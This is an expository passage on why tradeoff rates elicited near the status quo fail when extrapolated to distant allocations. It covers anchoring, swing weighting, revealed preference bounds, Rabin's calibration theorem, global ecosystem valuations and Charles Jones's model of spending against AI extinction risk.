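An irrelevant number can also affect the rate. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students marked whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then wrote the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.09.

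The answers were otherwise sensible, since every group offered more on average for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the general level of people's answers is arbitrary but the answers are consistent with each other. This weakens the internal scope test, a common way of checking surveys. Someone who settles on an arbitrary price for a small patch of forest can still name a suitably higher price for a large one, so the test won't reveal that the first price was arbitrary.

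The anchor changed how much money students offered for both wines but hardly changed the rate between them. Students with the lowest numbers offered 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the ordinary one, and those with the highest numbers offered 1.35 times as much. The anchor would therefore matter little in a weighted sum used only to trade wines against each other. But each student had the same anchor for every product. Weights taken from separate surveys may have different anchors, which would distort the rates between goods.

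Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In 2010, Oscar Bergman and colleagues found an anchoring effect that was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found no significant effect. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Maniadis, Lunzheng Li and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the original one. So anchors probably influence stated values, but a threefold difference is not typical.

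### Ranges and swing weights

Decision analysts often ask people how important each good is instead of asking about prices. They usually score each good from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, multiply the scores by weights that add up to 100%, and add the results. Someone might say that health should count for 40% and income for 60%. This answer has no definite meaning until the analyst states the ranges, because each weight is the value of moving from the worst level of that good to the best.

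Let the ranges be R_h for health and R_m for income, with weights w_h and w_m. One more unit of health adds w_h/R_h to the total, and one more dollar adds w_m/R_m, so the tradeoff rate is

(w_h/R_h) / (w_m/R_m).

Suppose someone gives healthy life 40% of the weight and income 60%, the options differ by up to five years of healthy life, and yearly income runs from $30,000 to $50,000. A healthy year then adds 0.08 to an option's total score and $1,000 of yearly income adds 0.03, so a healthy year is worth about $2,667 of yearly income. If a better-paid option extends the income range to $130,000 and the percentages stay the same, $1,000 adds only 0.006, so a healthy year is worth about $13,333 of yearly income.

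| | Income from $30,000 to $50,000 | Income from $30,000 to $130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of healthy life | 5 years | 5 years |
| Value of a healthy year, if the weights stay at 40% and 60% | $2,667 | $13,333 |
| Weights that keep a healthy year at $2,667 | 40% and 60% | 12% and 88% |

A person whose values have not changed should therefore lower the weight on health from 40% to 12%. In 1993 Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber compared the weights people gave under different ranges and found that people adjusted them far too little. People seem to answer a general question about whether health matters more than money, without considering the range. The rate calculated from their weights then depends on which options were listed.

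The standard fix is swing weighting. The analyst asks people to imagine an option with every good at its worst level, and to say which good they would raise to its best level first. That swing gets 100 points, and people score the other swings against it. In the narrow range above, someone might give 100 points to the extra $20,000 and 67 to the five healthy years, which gives weights of 60% and 40%. With the wider range, the extra $100,000 gets 100 points and the healthy years should get about 13. Because the question names both ends of each range, people can see what they are comparing. In a 1995 study, Gregory Fischer found that weights responded better to the range under swing weighting than when people rated importance, and better still when they made explicit tradeoffs.

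Swing weighting works for a fixed list of options, such as four job offers or three sites for an airport, but not for an optimizer that can add to the list. Suppose the optimizer finds a way to raise income to $500,000, and the analyst keeps the weights from the narrow range. The extra $470,000 is 23.5 times the range, so it adds 14.1 to the total, as much as 176 healthy years would. The respondent never judged that trade, having only compared $20,000 with five years.

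Analysts can replace the straight line between worst and best with a curve by asking people which level lies halfway between the two in value, but the curve also stops at the end of the range. They could ask again with a top income of $500,000, which would help if people could imagine that income well enough to judge it. However, analysts have to choose the range before the optimizer runs, and the optimizer may find an allocation outside it.

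### Constructed or discovered preferences

These effects have led to two views of what people do when they state a tradeoff rate. Slovic and others think that people often have no rate in mind before someone asks, and construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. In a research report, Tversky treats the fact that people's choices depend on how they are elicited as perhaps the main evidence for this view. Hausman made a harsher version of the point about contingent valuation, writing that respondents "invent their answers on the fly" (quoted by the OECD).

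Plott, who had earlier failed to eliminate preference reversals, proposed a different account in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. On this view, their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and partly random. Later answers become more consistent, so the first ones are poor evidence of what people want.

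Some experiments support each view. The buying and selling prices of a candy bar converged within three rounds, and Tuncel and Hammitt found smaller gaps among people with experience of the good. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants carefully before a mug experiment and found no significant gap, although Vossler and colleagues note that the result did not carry over to some other goods and groups. But when Kahneman and colleagues ran four mug markets in a row with the same students, announcing the price after each, the gap did not shrink. The sellers' median price was $5.25 every time, and the buyers' fell from $2.75 to $2.25 and stayed there.

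Plott's account and the constructive view could both be true of the same person. Plott's account seems right for cheap, familiar goods, where people soon notice a mistake and can try again. The constructive view fits better where people get no such feedback, as with a rare species or a small change in the risk of death.

Carson, Flores and Meade (2000), in *Contingent Valuation*, object that real preferences don't require experience, since people regularly buy products they have never owned, relying on related experiences, reviews and advertising. This is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss all surveys about unfamiliar goods. But a person buying a new kind of phone can ask someone who already has one, and can usually return it. Nobody has lived under an allocation far outside anything in history, and it may be impossible to reverse.

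If people construct their preferences when asked, there may be no fact beforehand about how they would trade health against knowledge in an extreme allocation, and a different question could produce a different rate. Applying a local weight to that allocation then also carries over the effects of the analyst's choices in writing the survey. Plott's view gives more support to local rates, especially those from people who have made the trade many times. It also leaves room for a true rate at the distant allocation, which people could discover by living there and correcting their mistakes. But that rate may differ from the local one, and people can't discover it beforehand if an optimizer moves straight to the distant allocation.

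## What judgments near the status quo can and cannot determine

Even if everyone had a settled tradeoff rate and reported it exactly, however the analyst asked, the analyst would know the rate only at the status quo and perhaps at a few nearby allocations. That is too little information to rank distant allocations.

A tradeoff rate between two goods is the ratio of their marginal values at the current allocation. It identifies the small exchanges of one good for the other that would leave overall value unchanged, but it does not determine which larger exchanges would do so.

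### Three functions with the same rate

Let x and y be the amounts of two goods, and let the status quo be ten units of each, written (10, 10). Three value functions that fit a person's rate there are

V₁ = x + y

V₂ = 11 ln(1 + x) + 11 ln(1 + y)

V₃ = 2√(xy).

V₁ is an equally weighted sum of the two goods. In V₂, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. V₃ multiplies the amounts of the two goods, so an allocation that lacks either one has a value of zero. The tradeoff rate, in units of y per unit of x, is 1 under V₁, (1 + y)/(1 + x) under V₂, and y/x under V₃. At the status quo, all three rates equal 1.

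| | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at (10, 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate at (11, 9) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Value of (10, 10) | 20 | 53 | 20 |
| Value of (500, 500) | 1000 | 137 | 1000 |
| Value of (1000, 0) | 1000 | 76 | 0 |
| Amount of x that makes up for having no y | 20 | 120 | no amount |

The values can be compared only within a column, because doubling all of a function's values changes neither its tradeoff rates nor its ranking. The difference between the 137 that V₂ assigns to (500, 500) and the 1000 that V₁ assigns to it is therefore meaningless. However, the functions also rank the allocations differently, and those differences are meaningful. Under V₁, the corner allocation (1000, 0) is as good as (500, 500). Under V₂, it is much worse than (500, 500) but better than the status quo. Under V₃, it is worse than the status quo.

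Careful questions near the status quo can show that the weighted sum is wrong. Even settled, honest answers vary from person to person, so any survey has some sampling error. In the Santiago study, the 95% interval for a point of quiet was about 15% either side of the estimate. An equally precise survey at (11, 9) among people whose values follow V₃ would put the rate between roughly 0.70 and 0.94, which excludes 1.

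Telling V₂ from V₃ is much harder. Their rates at (11, 9) differ by only 0.015, so the interval would have to be about eight times narrower. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the analyst would need about 64 times as many households, or nearly 10,000 instead of 150.

More precise local judgments don't really solve the problem, because V₂ and V₃ belong to a larger family. V₂ ranks allocations in the same order as (1 + x)(1 + y), and V₃ in the same order as xy. Other members rank them by (c + x)(c + y), where c is any positive number, and as c grows the ranking approaches that of the weighted sum. The rate at (11, 9) is (c + 9)/(c + 11), and the amount of x that makes up for having no y is 20 + 100/c. The corner (1000, 0) therefore beats the status quo only if c is above about 0.102. At c = 0.10 the rate at (11, 9) is 0.8198, and at c = 0.11 it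 is 0.8200. Whether 1000 units of x make up for losing all of y thus depends on the fourth decimal place of a local rate, and even that holds only if the true function belongs to this family.

### How far a straight line can be trusted

Extending a rate as a weighted sum amounts to what mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion. For a single good whose amount changes by d,

new value ≈ old value + slope × d.

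If the function is smooth, the error is at most ½Md², where d is the distance between the two points and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative between them. Doubling the distance can therefore quadruple the error. The part of V₂ that depends on x has a slope of 1 at the status quo, so the straight-line estimate adds 1 for every extra unit of x.

| Extra units of x | Value on the straight line | Value under V₂ |
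|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.4 |
| 990 | 990 | 49.6 |

Straight-line extrapolation can be especially inaccurate for losses, because curvature may increase as a good runs out. If y falls from ten to zero, the straight line predicts a loss of 10, but the loss under V₂ is 26.4. The curvature of V₂ in y is 121 times as large at zero as at the status quo. Under V₃, the curvature has no upper limit near zero, so no bound of the form ½Md² covers a path that ends at zero.

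Measuring the curvature at the status quo and correcting for it gives accurate estimates for small changes, but not necessarily for large ones. With one extra unit of x, the corrected estimate under V₂ is 0.955 and the true value is 0.957. With 990 extra units, the corrected estimate is a loss of more than 43,000, although the true change is a gain of about 50. Measuring higher derivatives at the status quo doesn't solve this, because the full Taylor series for V₂ converges only up to x = 21. Beyond that, adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse.

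A local rate is a reliable guide to small trades. Suppose someone offers a person 1.1 units of x for each unit of y. Under all three functions, the first small trades make the person better off. Under V₁, each further trade does too, until y runs out. Under V₂, the person is worse off than at the start once they have traded more than one unit of y, and under V₃, once they have traded more than about 0.91 units.

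The rate can also rule out some distant allocations. An allocation with x + y below 20 is worse than the status quo under all three functions. The same holds for every function with this rate in which more of a good is better and preferences are convex, meaning that people like a mixture of two equally good allocations at least as much as either one. With such preferences, a weighted sum can show that a distant allocation is worse than the status quo but not that it is better. Without convexity, a lower sum may not mean a worse allocation. This can happen when a good is worth little until there is enough of it, such as habitat that must be large enough to support a breeding population.

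### What choices establish without a formula

Economists can infer preferences from choices without assuming a particular formula for them. Suppose a shopper has $20, each unit of x or y costs $1, and the shopper buys ten of each. Then no other allocation that costs $20 or less is better for this shopper, and if more is always better, every allocation that costs less than $20 is worse. If prices change and the shopper picks a different allocation, the analyst gets another set of comparisons and can chain them together. The choices are inconsistent if a chain implies that A is at least as good as B, while another choice implies that B is strictly better than A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions.

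In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases at fixed prices satisfies GARP, some value function accounts for all of them. This function can always be chosen so that value rises in every good and slopes never increase. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) extends the result to infinitely many purchases. If budgets are linear, meaning that prices don't depend on how much the person buys, any consistent choices can be explained by convex preferences, which never rank a mixture below both of the options it combines. Such data therefore can't show that a consistent person prefers extremes to mixtures, even if they do. With budgets of other shapes, consistent choices may conflict with convex preferences.

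Afriat's proof also gives a recipe for a function that fits, and the recipe behaves strangely far from the data. Imagine a shopper whose true values follow V₃. At three different price ratios this person buys (10, 10), (11, 9) and (9, 11). One function built by Afriat's method takes the smallest of three weighted sums:

x + y, 0.905x + 1.106y, and 1.106x + 0.905y.

It fits all three purchases. It gives the status quo a value of 20 and the corner (1000, 0) a value of 905, although the shopper considers that corner worthless. With only the first purchase, the method would have produced the weighted sum x + y.

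Capping the function at 3√(xy) doesn't change the values of the three purchased allocations, which are about 20, because the cap there is about 30. The cap can only lower the value of the alternatives, so each purchase is still the best the shopper could afford, but every corner now has a value of zero.

The same method works for any finite set of consistent purchases at positive prices, as long as each purchase includes some of both goods. Afriat's construction yields a function that ranks some large enough corner above the status quo. A high enough ceiling of this kind yields another function that ranks no corner above the status quo. Both functions fit the data perfectly and represent convex preferences. So the mathematical premises in the argument against extrapolation don't rest on one contrived pair of formulas, and collecting more purchases near the status quo will not remove the disagreement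 about corners.

In 1982, the economist Hal Varian worked out what the choices do imply about allocations that nobody has picked. His method sorts these allocations into those that are worse than a given allocation under every function that fits the data, those that are better under every such function, and those that the data leave open. In the example, the first purchase is enough to show that (500, 500) is better than the status quo, because (500, 500) contains more of both goods. The same purchase also shows that an allocation with no y is worse than the status quo if it has less than 20 units of x. The purchase of (11, 9) raises that limit to 22. If the shopper also bought (15, 5) when x cost a third as much as y, the limit would rise to 30.

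The purchases don't determine whether any amount of x above 30, even a thousand units, would make up for losing all of y. The bounds are tight near the observed budgets because many comparisons overlap there. Further away, only the assumption that more is better remains, and it can't rank an allocation that has much more of one good and less of another.

Research on revealed preference has mostly tested whether choices are consistent and found bounds like Varian's. According to *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), little is known about how preference estimates from a finite number of pairwise choices behave. Data from choice experiments often take this form, as do the comparisons used to train language models. To get one answer instead of a wide range, the analyst has to assume a form for the value function.

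### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that a common assumption from expected utility theory can turn modest local judgments into absurd conclusions. In this theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome and judges a gamble by the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the usual version, the outcomes are levels of total wealth and the utility function u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

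Many people would refuse a bet on a fair coin in which they lose $100 on one side and gain $110 on the other. If a person would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, Rabin's theorem implies that they would also refuse any fair-coin bet that risks a couple of thousand dollars, even if the possible gain were $1 billion.

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple derivation. Refusing the small bet at wealth w means that

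u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because the person refuses the bet at wealth w, the $110 above w are together worth no more than the $100 below it. Since u is concave, the next dollar at w + 110 is worth at most the average of those 110, and a dollar at w − 100 is worth at least the average of the 100. An extra dollar at w + 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of what it is worth at w − 100, which is $210 lower. The person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so the same reduction applies to each further $210. After 100 such steps, when the person is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1/13,000 of what it was worth at the start.

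Now let a dollar at the person's current wealth be worth 1. The next $210 are worth at most 210, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. However large the gain, these amounts never add up to more than 210 × 11, or 2,310. Going down, each further $210 makes a dollar worth at least a tenth more. Losing eight steps of $210, which is $1,680, therefore costs at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402.

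This is more than any gain can be worth, so the person refuses every even bet that risks $1,680 or more.

A weighted sum, which values every dollar equally, predicts that people will take the small bet, and many don't. But it gives a sensible answer for an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a million dollars, while the smooth curve that explains the refusal does not. Replacing a weighted sum with a curved function therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions far from the status quo, since an analyst can also extrapolate local curvature too far.

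Rabin's premise is also less local than it may seem, because the proof needs the same refusal at many levels of wealth, not just at today's. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano objected that nobody who maximizes expected utility with realistic risk aversion would keep refusing across such a wide range. Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, replied that a narrower range is enough. If a person refuses an even bet of losing $100 or winning $110 throughout a $20,000 range of wealth, then at the bottom of that range they must refuse an even bet of losing $3,450 or winning $10 million, and they wouldn't pay even four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million.

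Many studies in health economics also assume expected utility with a concave utility function, as Lipman and Attema (2019) note in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*. Under that assumption, turning down moderate gambles over health would likewise imply absurd caution about larger ones.

Economists could see that the assumed form was wrong because people already have firm views about large bets. Hardly anyone thinks it reasonable to turn down a bet with equal chances of winning $10 million and losing $3,450. People may have weak views, or none, about an allocation unlike anything they have experienced, so an equally bad extrapolation could go unnoticed.

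### Replies to the theorem

The main replies keep the assumption that people refuse the small bet and change some other part of the theory. Many of the revised theories then predict something different about the large bet.

Cox and Sadiraj drop the assumption that people think in terms of total wealth. In one of their examples, a person's utility function for gains and losses assigns about −90 to a loss of $100 and y^0.9 to a gain of y dollars. This person needs a possible gain of about $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100, so they refuse an even bet of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth. Yet they accept an even bet of losing $1,680 or winning $3,412. The example still satisfies expected utility theory, which doesn't require outcomes to be levels of wealth. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that Rabin's argument counts against only one version of the theory.

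Rabin suspected that people refuse small bets because of loss aversion, which can affect such bets at any level of wealth. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused an even bet of losing €10 or winning €11. The researchers later posed two questions with identical final payments, adjusting the odds for each student to cancel out any distortion in how that student weighed probabilities. One version promised €11 and then offered a bet that could lose €10 or add another €11. The other, which involved no apparent loss, promised €1 and then offered a choice between €10 for certain and a gamble on €21 or nothing. In the first version 78% refused the gamble, compared with 62% in the second.

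A function of final wealth cannot explain that difference, so the experiment supports the view that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. Loss aversion also puts a kink in the value function at the status quo, so the function has no single slope there and cannot be Taylor-expanded around that point. But most students still refused when no outcome looked like a loss, so loss aversion may not fully explain the refusals, although this majority was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

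Cox and Sadiraj had already described a pattern of choices that loss aversion would not explain. Suppose a person prefers a sure gain of x dollars to an even gamble on x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. If the person has a concave utility function for gains, Rabin's argument again implies that they prefer $6,000 for certain to an even gamble on $4,000 or any other sum, however large. A similar pattern leads to absurd results in prospect theory, the best-known theory built on loss aversion. Cox and Sadiraj left open whether people choose this way.

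Later evidence suggests that some do. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an experiment that Cox, Sadiraj and others published in 2013, in which most of 41 German students preferred the sure amount at each of six levels from €3,000 to €110,000. Bleichrodt and colleagues think the students may have treated the sure amount as their reference point and seen the lower prize as a loss. They may also have weighted the 50% chance of the higher prize at less than half. Either explanation can avoid the absurd prediction, but each requires a further assumption about what happens at amounts nobody tested.

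Safra and Segal proved that similar results hold for many alternatives to expected utility in which people care about final wealth, provided that the theories are smooth and that attitudes to risk change in a regular way from one gamble to another. They also give an exception, based on the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment, in which outcomes below a benchmark, the value of the gamble itself, count twice as much as outcomes above it. This person refuses any 50-50 bet that could lose $100 unless the possible gain is at least $200, and accepts larger bets at the same ratio of gain to loss. The function that values outcomes has a kink at the benchmark, which moves with the gamble, so the small refusals never add up to a steep curve.

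Another assumption is that people accept the stated probabilities. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, keeps expected utility and total wealth but lets people have their own beliefs about the odds. Someone who refuses an apparently even bet may simply think that the bad side is more likely. Whitmeyer shows that an observer can infer from the refusal alone only that the person would refuse bets that are more extreme and less attractive. This conclusion is much weaker than Rabin's, but the refusal also reveals less about the person's beliefs and values, because the observer no longer knows which of them caused it.

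Another result casts doubt on whether refusing a small bet is evidence about how people value wealth at all. Most people already face large uncertainties, such as their health or the value of their investments. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that with enough of this background risk, taking a favourable small bet never lowers the chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then take the bet, however cautious they are. With plausible amounts of background risk, this covers many bets that people often refuse, such as losing $10 or winning $11. People who refuse them are probably judging each bet in isolation, so an analyst can't use their answers to derive a curve for total wealth.

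Adding random error to a choice model, as logit does, doesn't solve the extrapolation problem either. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that when choices are partly random, predictions from small-stakes choices can be counterintuitive. For example, the model may predict that the more risk-averse of two people will pick the safer gamble less often.

*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) avoids Rabin's conclusion by letting the strength of loss aversion change with the range of the gamble. In this theory, a person can refuse every sufficiently small 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount and still risk a large loss for a large enough gain. How large the gain must be depends on how loss aversion changes with the range, which we cannot infer from refusals of small bets.

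## Cases in which local values were multiplied up to totals

Economists often need a total value for something that people have valued only in small amounts. The quickest way to calculate it is to multiply the local rate by the whole amount. One group did this for all the world's ecosystems, and an economist did it for the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone.

### The world's ecosystems

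In *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital* (1997), Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues estimated how much nature contributes to human welfare each year. They divided the planet's surface into 16 types, such as open ocean and tropical forest, and nature's benefits into 17 services, such as flood protection and pollination. They collected values from more than 100 studies, many of which relied on willingness to pay, and calculated an average yearly value per hectare for each service. They then multiplied these averages by area and added up the results. For example, they valued open ocean at $252 per hectare per year, which came to $8.4 trillion a year for all 33.2 billion hectares.

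The total was $33 trillion a year, with a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. Costanza and colleagues compared this with a world gross national product (GNP) of $18 trillion. In *The value of ecosystem services*, a reply to critics, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues (1998) explained that they had mistakenly used the 1987 figure, and that the correct figure for 1994 was about $25 trillion.

Costanza and colleagues' estimate of $33 trillion for the world's ecosystem services holds only "at the current margin", meaning for small changes from today's amounts. They did not think that losing all ecosystems would cost this amount. In the original paper, they wrote that there would be no human welfare without natural capital, such as forests, soil and the atmosphere, so its total value is infinite. As an ordinary good becomes scarce, the price people would pay for one more unit rises only so far,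 but for an essential service it rises without limit as the supply approaches zero. Costanza and colleagues believed that many ecosystem services are essential in this way, but they mostly calculated as if the services were ordinary goods. This is one of their reasons for calling $33 trillion a minimum.

Critics objected mainly to the multiplication. Toman (1998), in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services*, and the economist Nancy Bockstael and co-authors, in 2000, argued that values for small changes don't give the price of losing the whole. A study values one hectare of wetland on the assumption that the others remain. Multiplying that value by the total area prices every hectare as if it were the only one lost.

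Daily, Söderqvist and colleagues (2000), a group of ecologists and economists that included Kenneth Arrow, took a similar view in *The Value of Nature and the Nature of Value*. One of them explained in Times Higher Education that a total value for something as big as the world's ecosystems isn't helpful, because nobody can live without the Earth. Like the National Research Council, the group wanted economists to value particular changes instead.

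The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejects even the local prices, arguing in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* (2008) that a price measures how scarce something is, not how much people depend on it. Wheat needs wind for pollination, but no farmer in Kansas would pay for more wind. He also thinks that some natural systems, such as the climate system, are too "lumpy" to price by the unit, because people either protect the whole system or lose it. The climate is a debatable example, since people can protect it to varying degrees. But if a system does collapse below some threshold, the price of a small change does not measure the harm from the collapse.

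Costanza and colleagues replied that national accounts use the same method. Statisticians value agriculture at price times quantity, although an economy without agriculture would collapse. Nobody takes agriculture's share of GNP to be the cost of losing all food. They also rejected Robert Ayres's objection that ecosystem services can't be worth more than GNP. Most of these services are not traded in markets, so GNP leaves them out. For larger changes, they agreed that economists need "dynamic, adaptive, non-linear models" of how the whole system would respond.

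This is a good defence of the total as an accounting measure, and Costanza never claimed much more for it. He told The New York Times (2014) that the estimate was imprecise but "almost definitely a pretty big number". But the same defence also means that the total can't serve as a weight in an objective. An optimizer that valued all ecosystems at $33 trillion a year would accept the destruction of all of them for $34 trillion a year of other goods.

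### The update

Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, repeated the calculation with newer studies and newer estimates of each ecosystem's area. The value per hectare was on average eight times as high as before. All figures below are yearly and in 2007 dollars.

| | With the 1997 values per hectare | With the 2011 values per hectare |
|---|---|---|
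| One hectare of coral reef | $8,384 | $352,249 |
| World total, 1997 areas | $45.9 trillion | $145.0 trillion |
| World total, 2011 areas | $41.6 trillion | $124.8 trillion |
| Loss from changes in land use, 1997–2011 | $4.3 trillion | $20.2 trillion |
| Coral reefs' part of that loss | $0.3 trillion | $11.9 trillion |

The same physical changes therefore cost either $4.3 trillion or $20.2 trillion a year, and coral reefs account for most of the difference. The estimated value of a reef rose 42-fold, mainly because researchers had done more studies of storm protection, erosion control and recreation. Values in the newer studies still range from $36,794 to $2,129,122 a hectare. Multiplied by the 28 million hectares of reef in the 2011 data, these would give between $1 trillion and $60 trillion a year, when world gross domestic product was about $75 trillion. A reef in front of a city protects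 more property than one beside an empty coast, so no single value per hectare can be right for both.

The multiplication also leaves out scarcity. By the study's estimates, the area of coral reef fell by more than half between 1997 and 2011, yet each column of the table uses the same value per hectare for both years.

Costanza and colleagues write that only dynamic models can assess more than marginal changes. They cite a 2002 model that simulates the economy and ecosystems together, in which ecosystem services were worth about 4.5 times gross world product. They apply that ratio to the economy of the early 2010s and get $347 trillion a year, nearly three times their own total. The model covers a different set of services, which may partly explain the gap. But they expected a higher figure from a model that includes how services depend on each other, which a sum of separate values ignores.

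### Prices that rise with scarcity

A simpler correction is to let the price of ecosystem services rise as they become scarcer relative to other goods. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast it should rise, using 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 contingent valuation studies. Willingness to pay rose by about 0.6% for each 1% increase in income, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 0.7%.

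To turn this into a price path, they assume a particular value function. If C is the amount of market goods and E the amount of ecosystem services, the tradeoff rate between them is proportional to (C/E)^0.6. The price of ecosystem services then grows each year by

0.6 × (growth of C − growth of E).

Because economies grow while ecosystems stagnate or shrink, the price of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year, doubling in about 41 years. The World Bank's national wealth accounts keep the value of a hectare of forest constant over time. Drupp and colleagues calculate that letting it rise would add about 40% to the present value of forest services other than timber. For public natural capital as a whole, the increase is 58% to 97%, depending on the discount rate.

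These corrections are much better than a fixed price for changes that unfold gradually. But the function cannot settle what the loss of everything would cost. It ranks outcomes in the same order as

aC^0.4 + bE^0.4,

and this sum stays above zero even when E is zero, so enough market goods can always make up for having no ecosystems. How much is enough follows from the 2014 total, in which ecosystem services are worth about 1.66 times world GDP at current prices. A weighted sum implies that people would be no worse off without any ecosystems if the economy were 2.66 times as large. Under the function that Drupp and colleagues use, it would have to be 2.66^2.5, or about 11.5, times as large.

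The answer is also very sensitive to the elasticity. At the ends of its 95% interval, the economy would have to be about 7 or about 26 times as large. If the elasticity were 1 or more, no amount of market goods would be enough, which is what Costanza and colleagues believe about natural capital. The surveys compare richer and poorer people who all live on a planet with working ecosystems, so they can't show whether the elasticity stays at 0.6 as those ecosystems disappear.

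### From small risks to certain death

The value of a statistical life, like the $1 million in the lumberjack example, comes from a similar multiplication. If people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million, which is close to the EPA's figure. Despite its name, this is a tradeoff rate between money and small risks, and these people haven't said what they would pay to avoid certain death.

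People can't keep paying at this rate for larger risks, because they run out of money. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year per person, so someone with 40 years left will consume about $2.24 million. At $1,000 for each 0.01% of risk, avoiding a 22% risk would use up nearly all of it.

A value function with curvature shows how the payment levels off. The economist Charles Jones uses a common one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), in which the well-being from a year's consumption c is a constant minus 1/c. Let death count as zero, ignore discounting, and set the constant so that the person pays for tiny risks at a rate of $10 million a life. If they can spread the cost evenly over their 40 years, the most they would pay to escape an immediate risk p is

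$10 million × p / (1 + 4.46p).

| Risk avoided | Payment at a constant rate | Payment with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $691,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.55 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.83 million |

The two columns differ by less than 50 cents for a 1-in-10,000 risk, too little for any survey or wage study of such risks to detect, but by more than $8 million for certain death. If the person is instead asked what they would accept in return for taking a risk, the same function implies that no sum of money would persuade them to take an immediate risk above about 18%, because extra consumption adds less and less to their well-being.

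### Extinction risk from AI

Jones applies the value of a statistical life to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). He suggests that if the danger comes within the next two decades, spending around 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified even without counting future generations, depending on how well the spending works. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

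The $100,000 is a fairly safe extrapolation, since curvature lowers it by only about 4% in the table above. Extrapolation becomes less safe when Jones calculates what share of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk. In his main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part.

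Jones first uses a linear approximation. After ten years, the average person's remaining life is worth $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption when discounted to the present. Half of a 1% risk to that life is worth 0.6 of a year's income. He subtracts 0.2, a term for how hard the risk is to reduce, and gets 0.4, which implies that society should spend 40% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones notes that the approximation is invalid for a share this large, and his full model gives 15.8%.

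The reason for the gap is visible in the equations. With Jones's numbers, the share of income s that society should spend solves

e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

in the full model, and 1 + 5s = 3 in the approximation. The exponential on the left reflects the falling effectiveness of spending, as each further dollar removes less risk than the last. The factor (1 − s)² reflects the rising value of money, as people who give up more of their income miss each further dollar more. Correcting only the effectiveness of spending lowers the answer from 40% to about 21%, and correcting only the value of money lowers it to about 19%. So an assumption about technology, on which no survey of people's values has any bearing, matters about as much as the curvature of their preferences.

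The error grows quickly with the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The last row below shows the results of his two equations for a 10% risk.

| Extinction risk | Share of GDP, approximation | Share of GDP, full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 15.8% |
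| 10% | 580% | about 40% |

Jones's broader conclusion does not depend on the exact share. When he changes one assumption at a time, the best level of spending stays above 5% of GDP. He also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs and was at least 1% in about 65% of them. In a third of the runs, however, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

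### The check from asteroid defence

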